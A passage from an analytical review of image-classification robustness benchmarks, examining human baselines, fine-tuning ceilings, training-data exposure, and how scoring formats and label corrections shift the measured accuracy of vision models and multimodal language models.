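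| Average person | – | 47.0 | 0.43 |
| Best person on each distortion | – | 55.2 | 0.52 |

EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers from 2022 and 2023. The usual subtraction gives a release gap of 61.3 points for ResNet-50, 31.3 for ViT-H and 22.3 for EVA-G. These gaps are too small because LAION-C has a much shorter label list, with only 16 classes. ViT-H scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs with those classes, so its real loss is about 42 points.

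Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C separates models better than older sets do. For nine networks trained on LAION-2B, they report a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, against an average of about 10% on other common robustness sets. The 27% covers all intensity levels, so it probably mixes differences between networks with differences between easy and hard levels. It is almost certainly too large to be the spread between the networks' total scores. The four LAION-2B networks with published totals score between 36.4% and 57.3%, and the standard deviation is only about 17 points across the full list of 16, which includes much weaker networks. ImageNet-R and most other older sets have no levels, so the comparison is unfair to them.

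The totals still separate strong models better than clean accuracy does. ViT-H and EVA-G differ by 1.2 points on ImageNet and by 10.2 on LAION-C. The team also compared how LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank 40 networks that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66. If there were no ties, the two benchmarks put 83% of network pairs in the same order.

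### The human baseline

Nineteen university students each saw 600 distorted pictures in a laboratory experiment, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Practice blocks used other distortions so that students could not learn the test distortions in advance.

The table compares the best student on each distortion with the best of the 16 networks. Its last two columns come from an experiment in which the team trained ViT-H on the distortions.

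| Distortion | Best person | Best network | GPT-4o | ViT-H before fine-tuning | ViT-H after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
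| Average | 55.2 | 70.5 | 54.1 | 57.3 | 87.7 |

People and the best networks score about the same on the first three distortions, but the networks lead by 18 to 41 points on the other three. EVA-G alone beats the human average of 55.2% by 12 points. That average overstates human performance because it combines the best human score on each of the six distortions. Each student apparently saw only two distortions, so no single person could have achieved it.

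In other respects the experiment was hard on people. Only about six students saw each distortion, so the "best person" is the best of a small group, and a score from 300 pictures is uncertain by about three points either way. The students had seconds to look at each picture and no practice with the distortions. The 50-cent bonus for blocks above 90% probably motivated few of them, since the average was 47%. With more time, people might well have matched the networks more clearly on Vertical Lines or Mosaic, but the networks' 35-point lead on Luminance Checkerboard is unlikely to disappear.

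A benchmark can still leave room for higher accuracy after models overtake people. The human score depends on the cues people can use in a glance, but a network can also use faint colour statistics or a strip of background at the edge of the picture. Li and colleagues suspect that some networks do this when stickers cover nearly the whole object. The human score of 55% is therefore not a ceiling, and a model can rise from 67% to 80% without the benchmark being flawed. But the higher score no longer means that the model recognises objects more as people do.

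The team tested that last point with error consistency, which measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a person is right on 50% of pictures and a model on 60%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of pictures. If they actually agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. Although the models had caught up with people in accuracy, κ between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.45, about the same as for older models in earlier work.

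GPT-4o labelled a mosaic of a piece of fruit "butterfly" because many of the tiles showed butterflies. When GPT-4o and Gemini got Stickers images wrong, they usually named something in the stickers instead of the picture behind them. GPT-4o scored about one point below the human best and seven points above the human average.

### What fine-tuning reveals

To test whether scores were low because the distortions destroy the objects completely, the team continued training ViT-H on about 336,000 distorted pictures made from ImageNet's training photographs. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. Its average accuracy across the six distortions rose from 57% to about 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs barely changed.

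Li and colleagues describe the fine-tuned scores as an upper bound that no ordinary model should be expected to reach, but they also say that more careful fine-tuning might do better, so the scores are better read as a rough ceiling. With 88% as the ceiling, EVA-G had already covered about three quarters of the distance from chance when the benchmark came out. On the Luminance Checkerboard distortion, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 98.6% without training on it, higher than the fine-tuned network's 97.8%.

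The ceiling on accuracy also differs greatly between distortions at their strongest level. On the strongest Vertical Lines, fine-tuning raised ViT-H's accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%, so images that seem impossible for people and most models to classify can still contain enough information to do so. On the strongest Stickers, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 8.1% to 14.3%, which suggests that little information survives.

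The paper's level-by-level results for Stickers and Geometric Shapes don't match the averages it reports for the same network. Before fine-tuning, the level-by-level results average 45.4% for Stickers and 12.3% for Geometric Shapes, while the reported averages are 24.6% and 64.4%. The level-by-level averages are close to BEiTv2-L's 43.8% and 11.8%, so the team may have mixed up results from two models. For the other four distortions, the two sets of results agree to within a few tenths of a point before fine-tuning. The gain on Stickers could therefore be about 16 points instead of 43, but the gain on Mosaic looks reliable.

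If the distortions enter a model's training data, its LAION-C score will no longer measure what it was meant to measure. The 30-point gain from a modest amount of extra training is larger than the difference between ViT-B/16 and EVA-G, and it resembles the jump on ImageNet-D after training on pictures from the same generator. Li and colleagues ask people not to train on LAION-C, but the images and the code for making more are both public. The distortions are more likely to enter training data indirectly, through the random distortions that developers routinely apply to training images. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie that some methods that seemed to make networks robust worked because their distortions resembled ImageNet-C's.

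Contamination would probably be detectable, because fine-tuning helped most at the strongest distortion levels, where ordinary models fail. A new model's score would be suspect if it reached 90% on the strongest Vertical Lines but had only a normal lead at the weaker levels.

### Exposure or generalisation

LAION-C was motivated by the concern that high scores on older test sets may reflect exposure to similar images in training. The best experiments on this question use drawings and paintings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured how similar each test image is to its nearest neighbour in LAION. A CLIP model recognised 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings with no close neighbour and up to 69% of those with a near copy. Common objects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to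 have near copies, so the researchers also ran an experiment to test whether the copies caused the difference.

The researchers began with about 200 million web images plus ImageNet's training photographs. For each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch, they deleted every web image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet training photograph did. This removed 8.3 million images and left the web collection no closer to the test set than ImageNet was. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained from scratch on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2% without the deletions. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet hardly changed. A network trained only on ImageNet, with equal clean accuracy, would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still led by about 30 points, so near copies in its training data could not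 be the main explanation for its lead.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) replied to the first study a year later, and all five of that study's authors worked on it. It pointed out that deleting the closest drawings leaves all the others. At least 6% of the reduced collection still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar pictures. A model that has seen millions of sketches of other things has had practice with sketches, even if it has never seen the one it is tested on.

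This time they removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and kept only images that these classifiers sorted with high confidence. That gave 57 million photographs. On test sets of drawings and other renditions, which they had cleaned in the same way, CLIP scored as follows:

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
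|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 13 million of the photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in training, the model lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The random sample also differs from the photographs in including many mixed or unclear images, but this doesn't explain the loss, because swapping in renditions alone restored the score (last row). The loss was about as large for training sets of 4 million images as for 57 million, the largest size tested, though the largest models use billions.

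Together, the two studies indicate that CLIP doesn't need to have seen a near-duplicate of the test image, but does need to have seen its style. This is good evidence that ImageNet-R saturated at least partly because models had been exposed to its styles in training, and not only because they learned better.

Neither study settles the question for blur and noise. Neither tested models on ImageNet-C, and nobody in this debate seems to have trained a model on LAION with the blurry or noisy images removed. That experiment would be difficult, since blur varies by degree and most web photographs have been compressed to some extent. Li and colleagues extend the finding about style to distortions by analogy, which is plausible but untested.

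OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 57.8% on LAION-C, while ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. This gap is indirect evidence against the strongest version of the exposure claim, because web-trained models should lose their lead on new distortions if their ImageNet-C scores came mostly from seeing similar ones in training. Li and colleagues call the result reassuring and conclude that the best models have made real progress on unexpected input.

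It is less clear that training on web data explains the strong results. ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of labelled photographs, scored 47.1%, compared with 36.4% for ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B, although the two had the same clean accuracy. ViT-B/16 divides images into smaller patches, which may matter more here than its training data. EVA-G, which ranked first, was pre-trained on 30 million images, a small fraction of the number in LAION-2B.

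EVA's training method may be part of the answer. During pre-training, the network learns to predict the hidden parts of pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest prepares it for covered objects. The Stickers results are consistent with this, since the four networks trained this way (two EVA and two BEiTv2 models) have the four highest scores among the 16. But on Geometric Shapes, which also covers the object, EVA-G scored 81.0% while the two BEiTv2 models scored below 12%, the lowest of all. Either the explanation is incomplete or those BEiTv2 figures are wrong. If the explanation holds, it also weakens the idea of a distortion that is new to every model, because the training method can expose a model to similar distortions even when web data does not.

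### ImageNet-C and LAION-C since the release

Li and colleagues consider ImageNet-C nearly saturated because average accuracy stayed near or above 60% at every distortion strength. That average covers many models, so it doesn't show how close the best ones are to the ceiling. The plateau on the 16-class version is stronger evidence of saturation, but hardly anyone else uses that version. There is a better case that ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unfamiliar distortions than that it no longer separates them.

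Other researchers still find differences on common distortions. Siméoni and colleagues published DINOv3 in August 2025, two months after LAION-C came out, and included ImageNet-C in their robustness comparison, where DINOv3 did best. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four CLIP and two DINOv2 networks on nine kinds of distortion, including compression, fog and Gaussian noise. The team measured how much the list of numbers a network produces for an image changes when the image is distorted. The changes were large enough for them to call all six networks generally non-robust. Glass blur, which resembles looking through frosted glass, lowered the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

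These models are older than DINOv3, and different scores do not always change the conclusion. Still, ordinary image distortions lowered their accuracy despite their web training. If exposure to such distortions were enough to make models robust, the drop should have been very small.

There seem to be no published LAION-C scores for models released after the paper, although some may be in the appendix of a study on another subject. The 16 networks with detailed scores also don't include SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, which came out a few months before the paper. The most recent multimodal language models with a result are the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It is therefore unknown how much newer models have closed the 20-point gap between EVA-G and the fine-tuned ViT-H.

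## What later models are tested on, and how scoring changes the result

ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet-D, PUG: ImageNet and ImageNet-E, like LAION-C, have few or no scores from later models. Developers publish large tables of results with each new vision model, but the robustness benchmarks in those tables have hardly changed since about 2021. Where later scores exist, how testers collect them can change the result by more than the progress they are trying to measure.

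### The sets in recent model papers

Bolya and colleagues list zero-shot scores for Perception Encoder (April 2025) on ImageNet and five robustness sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. For DINOv3 (August 2025), Siméoni and colleagues use the same five and add ImageNet-C. All six robustness sets date from 2019 or 2020, and neither paper's table includes an image-classification set released since 2023. Both tables include Google's SigLIP 2, though Bolya and colleagues ran some of its tests themselves because Google had not reported scores for every set. Both papers come from Meta, so they can't represent the whole field, and developers may have chosen other test sets in 2026.

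DINOv3 does report results on one newer robustness set, COCO-O (2023), but for a different task. COCO-O tests object detection, in which a model has to draw a box around each object and name it. It shows the object classes of COCO, the standard detection benchmark, under six kinds of shift. A detector built on DINOv3 scored 66.4 on COCO-O and 65.6 on ordinary COCO, so it did no worse on the shifted images.

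To cover what the standard sets miss, Bolya and colleagues also scored ObjectNet with its full list of classes and added iNaturalist 2017 (photographs of plant and animal species) and Dollar Street (household objects from homes around the world). Perception Encoder reached 41.1% on iNaturalist and 62.3% on Dollar Street. Both scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but both datasets predate 2023 and neither was designed to make strong models fail.

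The Perception Encoder team also used the five older sets during development, judging each change to the training recipe by ImageNet accuracy and by an average over ImageNet and the five sets. For example, stronger random cropping, colour changes and flips raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. The final scores come from the same sets that helped to choose the recipe, so Prabhu and colleagues' worry about overfitting through repeated use applies here.

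### Saturated or unused

The table compares Perception Encoder with the best zero-shot score from three Google models of 2021 to 2023 (BASIC, CoCa and LiT-22B). The last column comes from Siméoni and colleagues, who trained a linear probe on Perception Encoder. Accuracies are top-1, in percent.

| Benchmark | Best older Google model, zero-shot | Perception Encoder, zero-shot | Perception Encoder, linear probe |
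|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.3 | 85.4 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 96.5 | 96.5 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 77.6 | 76.5 | 71.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 90.2 | 92.6 | 89.0 |
| ObjectNet | 87.6 | 88.2 | 80.2 |

Zero-shot scores on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have not risen since 2023, but only ImageNet-R is clearly near its ceiling. On ImageNet-V2, three classifiers that Google trained on billions of labelled images scored between 81.3% and 83.2% in a slightly different test, so zero-shot scores have levelled off below what is achievable. Akhtar and colleagues would call that stagnation. ImageNet-Sketch could be stagnating or near its ceiling, because nobody seems to have established what its ceiling is.

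The last two columns describe the same network with the same 448-pixel input. Training a probe raised its ImageNet accuracy by 3.9 points but lowered its ObjectNet accuracy by 8.0. The gap between the two sets (ImageNet minus ObjectNet) went from −2.8 points to 9.1 with no change to the network. The length of the label list may explain part of this, since a probe trained on ImageNet has 1,000 outputs unless testers switch off the ones that a smaller set lacks. The scoring method also affects how saturated a set looks. On ImageNet-A, Perception Encoder leads the "g" size of SigLIP 2 by 2.1 points zero-shot and by 4.4 with a probe.

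The newer sets are missing from these tables even though models still score well below their ceilings. The best known score is 42.2% on ImageNet-Hard, against a ceiling of perhaps 72% to 76%, and 67.5% on LAION-C, against about 88%. A likely reason is that developers want to compare their model with earlier ones. Google never released CoCa, BASIC or LiT-22B, so nobody outside the company can run them on a new set, and a column for that set would have no scores for the strongest rivals. Language-model developers tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it, according to Deveci and Ataman. Vision developers, by contrast, seem to keep reporting ImageNet-R years after it stopped separating the best models.

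### Language models with the full label list

Cost is a small obstacle to testing multimodal language models. For *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) paid about $224 to classify six image sets with GPT-4o and about $10 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The team, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to compare such models with specialist vision networks on the tasks those networks were built for. For most tasks they broke the work into small questions. To find an object, for instance, a program split the picture into a three-by-three grid, asked the model which cells contained part of the object, discarded the rest and repeated this on what remained. GPT-4o's detection score was 60.6 with this method, up from 17.7 when it was asked directly for coordinates.

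Classification needed no such steps. The model received the full list of classes and 100 pictures at a time, and named a class for each picture. The team turned the other tasks into classification questions because they had noticed early on that these models classify fairly well. For each model, they tried several prompts on a small validation set and kept the best.

The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. Model Soups is a large classifier made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one network. The 3D corruptions, from 2022, add effects that are consistent with the depth of the scene.

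| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C | 3D corruptions | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups ViT-G | 90.9 | 84.2 | – | – | 95.5 | 74.2 |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 93.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 71.6 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 84.4 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8 | 75.8 | 55.7 | 56.9 | 82.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9 | 69.8 | 56.1 | 56.2 | 71.4 | 57.2 |
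| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 54.5 | 40.8 | 41.4 | 70.4 | 57.4 |
| o4-mini | 55.9 | 47.0 | 37.2 | 36.7 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5 | 49.4 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 34.5 | 34.4 | 65.1 | 47.1 |

The model labeled "OpenCLIP H" is probably not the original OpenCLIP network of that size. Its scores are within 0.2 points of those Bolya and colleagues list for DFN-H+, a later CLIP-type model, on all four test sets that appear in both tables.

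GPT-4o is less accurate than that specialist on every set, but it doesn't look less robust. From ImageNet to ImageNet-C, GPT-4o loses 14.7 points and the specialist loses 17.4. On sketches, they lose about 10 and 11 points respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet starts from a much lower ImageNet accuracy and loses more on ImageNet-C (22.1 points).

Some of these figures may be misleading. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores higher on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while every other model in the table drops, so its result may be due to noise or a lucky prompt. The o4-mini scores come from requests of 100 pictures each. In a separate test on 500 pictures, its accuracy fell steeply as the number of pictures per request grew, while that of OpenAI's larger reasoning models, o1 and o3, improved. On a sample of 1,000 pictures, o3 scored 78.0% on ImageNet and GPT-4o 76.7%, a difference well within sampling error.

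All these sets have been online for years, so the models may have trained on the test pictures. Ramachandran and colleagues looked for signs of this using photographs posted online after the models' release, and found none. But the examples they show cover detection, segmentation and depth, so they give little evidence of whether a model has memorised ImageNet's labels.

Qwen2-VL got 55.5% of ImageNet right when choosing from the full list of classes, compared with an average of 92.7% on the multiple-choice questions in *Revisiting MLLMs*. The datasets differ, but that probably doesn't explain most of the 37-point gap.

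### Discarded and misread answers

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague measured the effect of format directly in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). They ran five multimodal language models on 31,250 ImageNet validation photographs from 625 classes and compared up to three formats for each model: a prompt with all 1,000 class names, a prompt with no list and, on a sample of 625 photographs, a question with four options. The test covers only ordinary ImageNet photographs, so applying its results to a robustness set is an extrapolation.

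With all 1,000 ImageNet class names in the prompt, models sometimes give an answer that isn't on the list. For a photograph of a lens cap, Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens", which is not one of the classes. Such answers made up 0.9% of the total for InternVL3.5, 5.3% for GPT-4o, 10.5% for Qwen3-VL and 26.8% for LLaVA-OneVision. Earlier studies counted them all as wrong.

Kisel and colleagues instead used a text-embedding model to find the class name closest to each stray answer, and counted that class as the model's answer. This raised accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7% for LLaVA-OneVision, from 63.9% to 66.7% for Qwen3-VL and from 75.4% to 76.4% for GPT-4o. A few of GPT-4o's stray answers were exact ImageNet class names from OpenAI's widely used list, which differs in places from the corrected names in the prompt.

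The same matching step also determines the score when the model isn't given a list of class names. Older studies searched the free-form answer for a class name and concluded that open questions always give worse results than a list. With the nearest-name method, open questions scored higher than the list for LLaVA-OneVision (62.0% vs. 52.7%) and Qwen3-VL (68.7% vs. 66.7%), but lower for GPT-4o (70.9% vs. 76.4%) and InternVL3.5 (59.2% vs. 64.3%).

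The choice of text network matters almost as much as the choice of model. Qwen3-VL's open answers scored 57.7% with Sentence-BERT, a common general-purpose text network, and 68.7% with the best alternative. Most of that gain came from putting each class name into a set of caption templates and averaging the results, as CLIP's testers do. Kisel and colleagues chose the best text network for each model using the same photographs they reported scores on, so these figures are slightly inflated.

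Small choices in how testers send the pictures can be just as important:

- **Pictures per request.** LLaVA-OneVision fell from 42.6% with one picture per request to 27.2% with ten. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL barely changed.
- **Order.** When all ten pictures in a request came from the same class, GPT-4o rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to repeat one label for the whole batch. Many image sets store each class in its own folder, so a tester who sends files in stored order would get this bonus by accident.
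- **Names or numbers.** Asking for a class number instead of a name cut Qwen3-VL from 64.2% to 48.0% and LLaVA-OneVision from 42.6% to 7.7%.

Qwen3-VL's accuracy with the full list and the original labels ranged from 48% to 77%, although the model was the same and the sample of photographs differed only slightly.

### Easy wrong options

Multiple-choice questions have a larger effect. Kisel and colleagues tested these on the sample of 625 photographs, one per class. They varied which labels the options included, but in the runs shown below, one of the four was always the original ImageNet label. For the three wrong options, they used random classes, the classes whose names are closest in meaning to the right one according to the language model BERT, or the classes that EVA-02, a strong classifier, most often confuses with the right one.

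| Wrong options | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-OneVision | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 999 other classes | 74.7 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 42.6 | – |
| 3 that EVA-02 confuses | 90.7 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.9 | 55–65% |
| 3 with similar names | 95.9 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 80–84% |
| 3 at random | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98–99% |

The best and worst models are 32 points apart with the full list of options, but less than half a point apart when the wrong options are random. The pictures are the same in both cases, so the format alone causes the saturation.

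*Revisiting MLLMs* found that similar-sounding options lowered Qwen2-VL's score by only 2.3 points in a single run with up to 26 options, which made multiple-choice scores look trustworthy. When Kisel and colleagues chose options in a similar way, scores fell by 3.8 to 10.7 points. Their confidence intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same 625 photographs. Another sample could move a score near 75% by about three points either way, which is smaller than these drops.

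Multiple-choice scoring also hides bad labels. Annotators who relabelled the 625 photographs rejected the original label for 88, in 33 cases because they found no ImageNet object. GPT-4o still picked the original label on nearly every one when the alternatives were random, since it was the closest of the four options. Label errors therefore limit full-list scores but have little effect on multiple-choice scores, so a ceiling estimated for one format can't be used for the other.

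The last column of the table measures how many of a model's full-list mistakes the options turn into correct answers:

share of misses recovered = (score with options − full-list score) / (1 − full-list score)

For GPT-4o with confusable options this is (0.907 − 0.747) / (1 − 0.747), or 63%. The share varies little between models, although their full-list scores differ widely. This makes it possible to estimate what a change of format would do to a release gap. Let *c* be a model's clean accuracy, *h* its accuracy on the hard set, both with the full list, and *r* the share of misses recovered. If *r* is the same on both sets, the gap with options is

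(c + r(1 − c)) − (h + r(1 − h)) = (1 − r)(c − h)

The share of the gap that appears to close is *r*. Pure guessing gives *r* = 1/4 with four options and 1/2 with two. With the values in the table, switching from the full list to four options would appear to close between 55% and 99% of the gap for a model that had not improved.

After chance correction, the gap still seems to close by 40% to 53% when the options are the most confusable ones and by about 98% when they are random.

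On ImageNet-Hard, the best classifier scores 42.2%. If choosing from four options, with wrong answers drawn from EVA-02's most common confusions, recovered 55% to 65% of its misses, its score would rise to between 74% and 80%. That would match or exceed the estimated ceiling without any improvement in recognition. The true effect could be smaller, because a model may recover fewer misses on images it can't make out at all. Options can also work against a model, as they did for LLaVA in ImageNet-D's two-choice test.

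### Corrected labels

Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to mark every ImageNet object in each of the 31,250 photographs. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any accepted label. About 38% of the photographs have more than one accepted label, and for 9.5% the annotators accepted one or more classes but not the original label. The study left out most wild animals, which non-experts can't label reliably.

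| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1 | 47.9 | +10.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 70.6 | +8.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3 | 72.6 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 76.7 | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 | +6.0 |
| SigLIP 2, size g | 84.1 | 87.1 | +3.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2 | 88.9 | +0.7 |
| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 90.0 | −0.1 |

Models that learned less from ImageNet's own labels gained more from the new labels. EVA-02, which trained on the original labels, lost 5.8 points on images where its answer matched the old label but not a new one, and gained 5.7 on others. GPT-4o lost 3.6 and gained 9.6. Guo's audit of ImageNet-Hard found the same pattern in BEiTv2-L, which had apparently learned to reproduce ImageNet's mistakes.

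Kisel and colleagues conclude that much of the weakness reported for multimodal language models comes from bad labels and poor test formats. Correcting the labels cut GPT-4o's deficit against EVA-02 by a little under half, from 13.7 points to 7.7. The scoring rule also gives every model credit for the 4.3% of photographs without any valid label. With those photographs excluded, GPT-4o scores 81.6% and EVA-02 89.6%, a deficit of 8.0 points, so the conclusion still holds.

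The new labels are not perfect either. In a second group check, annotators reviewed the photographs whose original label had been rejected, and saw predictions from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 without the models' names. They adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or beside another label, in about half of the cases. They may sometimes have deferred to a plausible suggestion, but the result also means that careful people had missed or misnamed many objects the first time.

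ImageNet-Hard has several times as many wrong labels as these photographs, so correcting them would probably raise the scores of multimodal language models more there. Comparing a later score on corrected labels with a release score on the original labels could overstate progress by several points.

### What a later score has to state

A later score can be compared with a release score only if four things match or the tester reports them so that readers can adjust.

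The number of answer options and the method of choosing the wrong ones affect scores the most. With four options, the same model can score 90.7% or 99.6% on the same pictures, depending on how the wrong ones are chosen.

A description of the label set has to include the number of classes, their exact names, and any rule that accepts several labels or treats near-synonyms as one. Kisel and colleagues count "sunglass" and "sunglasses" as the same class. For a language model, the tester also needs to report how answers outside the label set were handled, how many images each request contained, and in what order.

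Resolution has a smaller effect, mostly on the hard test sets. Bolya and colleagues list results for EVA-CLIP-18B, a very large image-text model, at two input sizes. Going from 224 to 336 pixels raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on ImageNet, 1.4 on ObjectNet and 1.6 on ImageNet-A. A reader who isn't told the input size could mistake those gains for greater robustness. Companies that sell access to closed models may also shrink images before passing them to the model, and outside testers can't always control this.

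The scoring procedure is the fourth, since zero-shot and linear-probe results for one network can differ by 12 points in the gap alone.

Testers can check all of this at once by running an old model through the new procedure. If an open model from the release table, such as ResNet-50 or CLIP ViT-B/16, gets its published score again, the two procedures match. If it scores 20 points higher, the difference comes from the scoring. Open models work better for this than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro because companies change and withdraw versions of their closed models.

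The newer benchmarks differ in how easily the original test could be repeated on later models. Guo has already followed the original procedure for ImageNet-Hard. Testers could use LAION-C's published prompt to give a new multimodal language model the same test as GPT-4o. For PUG: ImageNet, they would have to rerun the image-text models to find out how many labels the models chose from. A new test comparable with ImageNet-D's language-model scores would need to offer the same two options for every picture.

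## Pipelines that can produce fresh test images

Rerunning an old model can show that the scoring procedure has changed, but not that later models have trained on the published test images. With some newer benchmarks, testers can use new images instead, because the makers also published a way to produce them. *PUG* includes a Python interface that renders an image from a scene described in a short file. Making new *ImageNet-D* images takes only written prompts and a public diffusion model.

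How much this helps depends on how the tester uses the pipeline. Producing new images with the same procedure removes any advantage a model gained from memorising the old ones. Filtering a new pool of images with a stronger model makes the test difficult again. Adding factors missing from the first version, such as snow or smoke, makes the test cover more conditions.

### New pictures from the same recipe

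A diffusion model given the prompt "a backpack in the wheat field" generates a different backpack and a different field each time. A later model that had memorised the 4,835 published ImageNet-D images would score lower on a second set generated from the same prompts, and the size of the drop would measure the memorisation. With sets of that size, a model scoring about 50% would have to drop by more than two points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

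Rendering gives less variety. The Unreal Engine should draw the same object from the same angle almost identically each time, so a fresh PUG: ImageNet would need new angles, backgrounds or objects.

Drawing new test images from the same pipeline cannot make a benchmark harder, because a model that has become better at recognising objects in odd places will do as well on the new images as on the old ones. It also does not stop a model from gaining an advantage by training on images made the same way. The ResNet-18 trained on easy images from ImageNet-D's prompts more than tripled its score without seeing the test images, and it would presumably keep that advantage on every later draw.

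A new test set built by the same method may not be equally difficult. ImageNet-V2, a second validation set collected by ImageNet's original method, is the nearest precedent. GPT-4o and Perception Encoder both score five to six points lower on it than on ImageNet. Overfitting to the older set could explain part of the drop, but zero-shot models have no layer fitted to ImageNet's labels, so the new photographs are probably somewhat harder. A second ImageNet-D would have the same problem, because graduate students chose the good pictures by eye and other students would choose differently. A tester would therefore need to score several old models on both versions to measure the change in difficulty.

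### Filtering again with a stronger model

Filtering made ImageNet-D hard, so repeating the selection with a 2026 model would lower scores again. But a stronger filter model also leaves a worse mix of images.

Let *f* be the share of valid pictures that the filter model gets wrong, and *e* the share of pictures in the pool that are themselves wrong because the object is missing or unrecognisable. If the model misses the label on practically every wrong picture, then

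valid share of the failures ≈ f / (f + e)

The table assumes that *e* is 1% and that the tester wants 5,000 valid hard pictures. The machine time assumes three seconds per picture, about the speed of CNS-Bench, a 2025 pipeline. The last column assumes that the people checking the failures approve every valid picture and mistakenly approve 5% of the invalid ones.

| Filter model's error rate on valid pictures (f) | Valid share of its failures | Pool needed | Failures to check by hand | GPU-hours | Wrong labels in the final set |
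|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 100,000 | 6,000 | 83 | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 500,000 | 10,000 | 417 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 17% | 2,500,000 | 30,000 | 2,083 | 20% |

From the first row to the last, machine time grows 25-fold and checking grows fivefold. The last column shows a more serious problem. Checkers who were good enough for the weak filter model leave one label in five wrong with the strong one, which lowers the ceiling accordingly. The share of generated pictures that are wrong depends on the generator, so it stays the same when the filter model improves. If the filter model improved tenfold, the generator would also have to improve tenfold to keep the mixture as clean.

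Guo ran ImageNet-Hard's filter on ImageNet's validation images, which provides a check on the formula. The results imply that CLIP failed on about 1.7% of the correctly labelled images. With 11.1% of all labels wrong, the formula predicts that only 13% of CLIP's failures would be valid, but the true share was 46%. The prediction was too low because CLIP matched the wrong label in at least one crop for about 84% of the mislabelled images, so they never counted as failures. Multiplying *e* by the share of mislabelled images on which the model does not match the given label corrects this.

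The correction probably matters less for generated images. A wrong ImageNet label often names a similar object or something else in the scene, so a model can match it by accident. If a diffusion model draws a shapeless lump instead of a ladle, few models will answer "ladle". The table is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast, but the direction is the same for ImageNet photos and generated images.

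Filtering again also makes new scores incomparable with old ones, because the selection effect then penalises a different family of models. Researchers have to rescore older models to measure the field's progress.

### New factors and stronger settings

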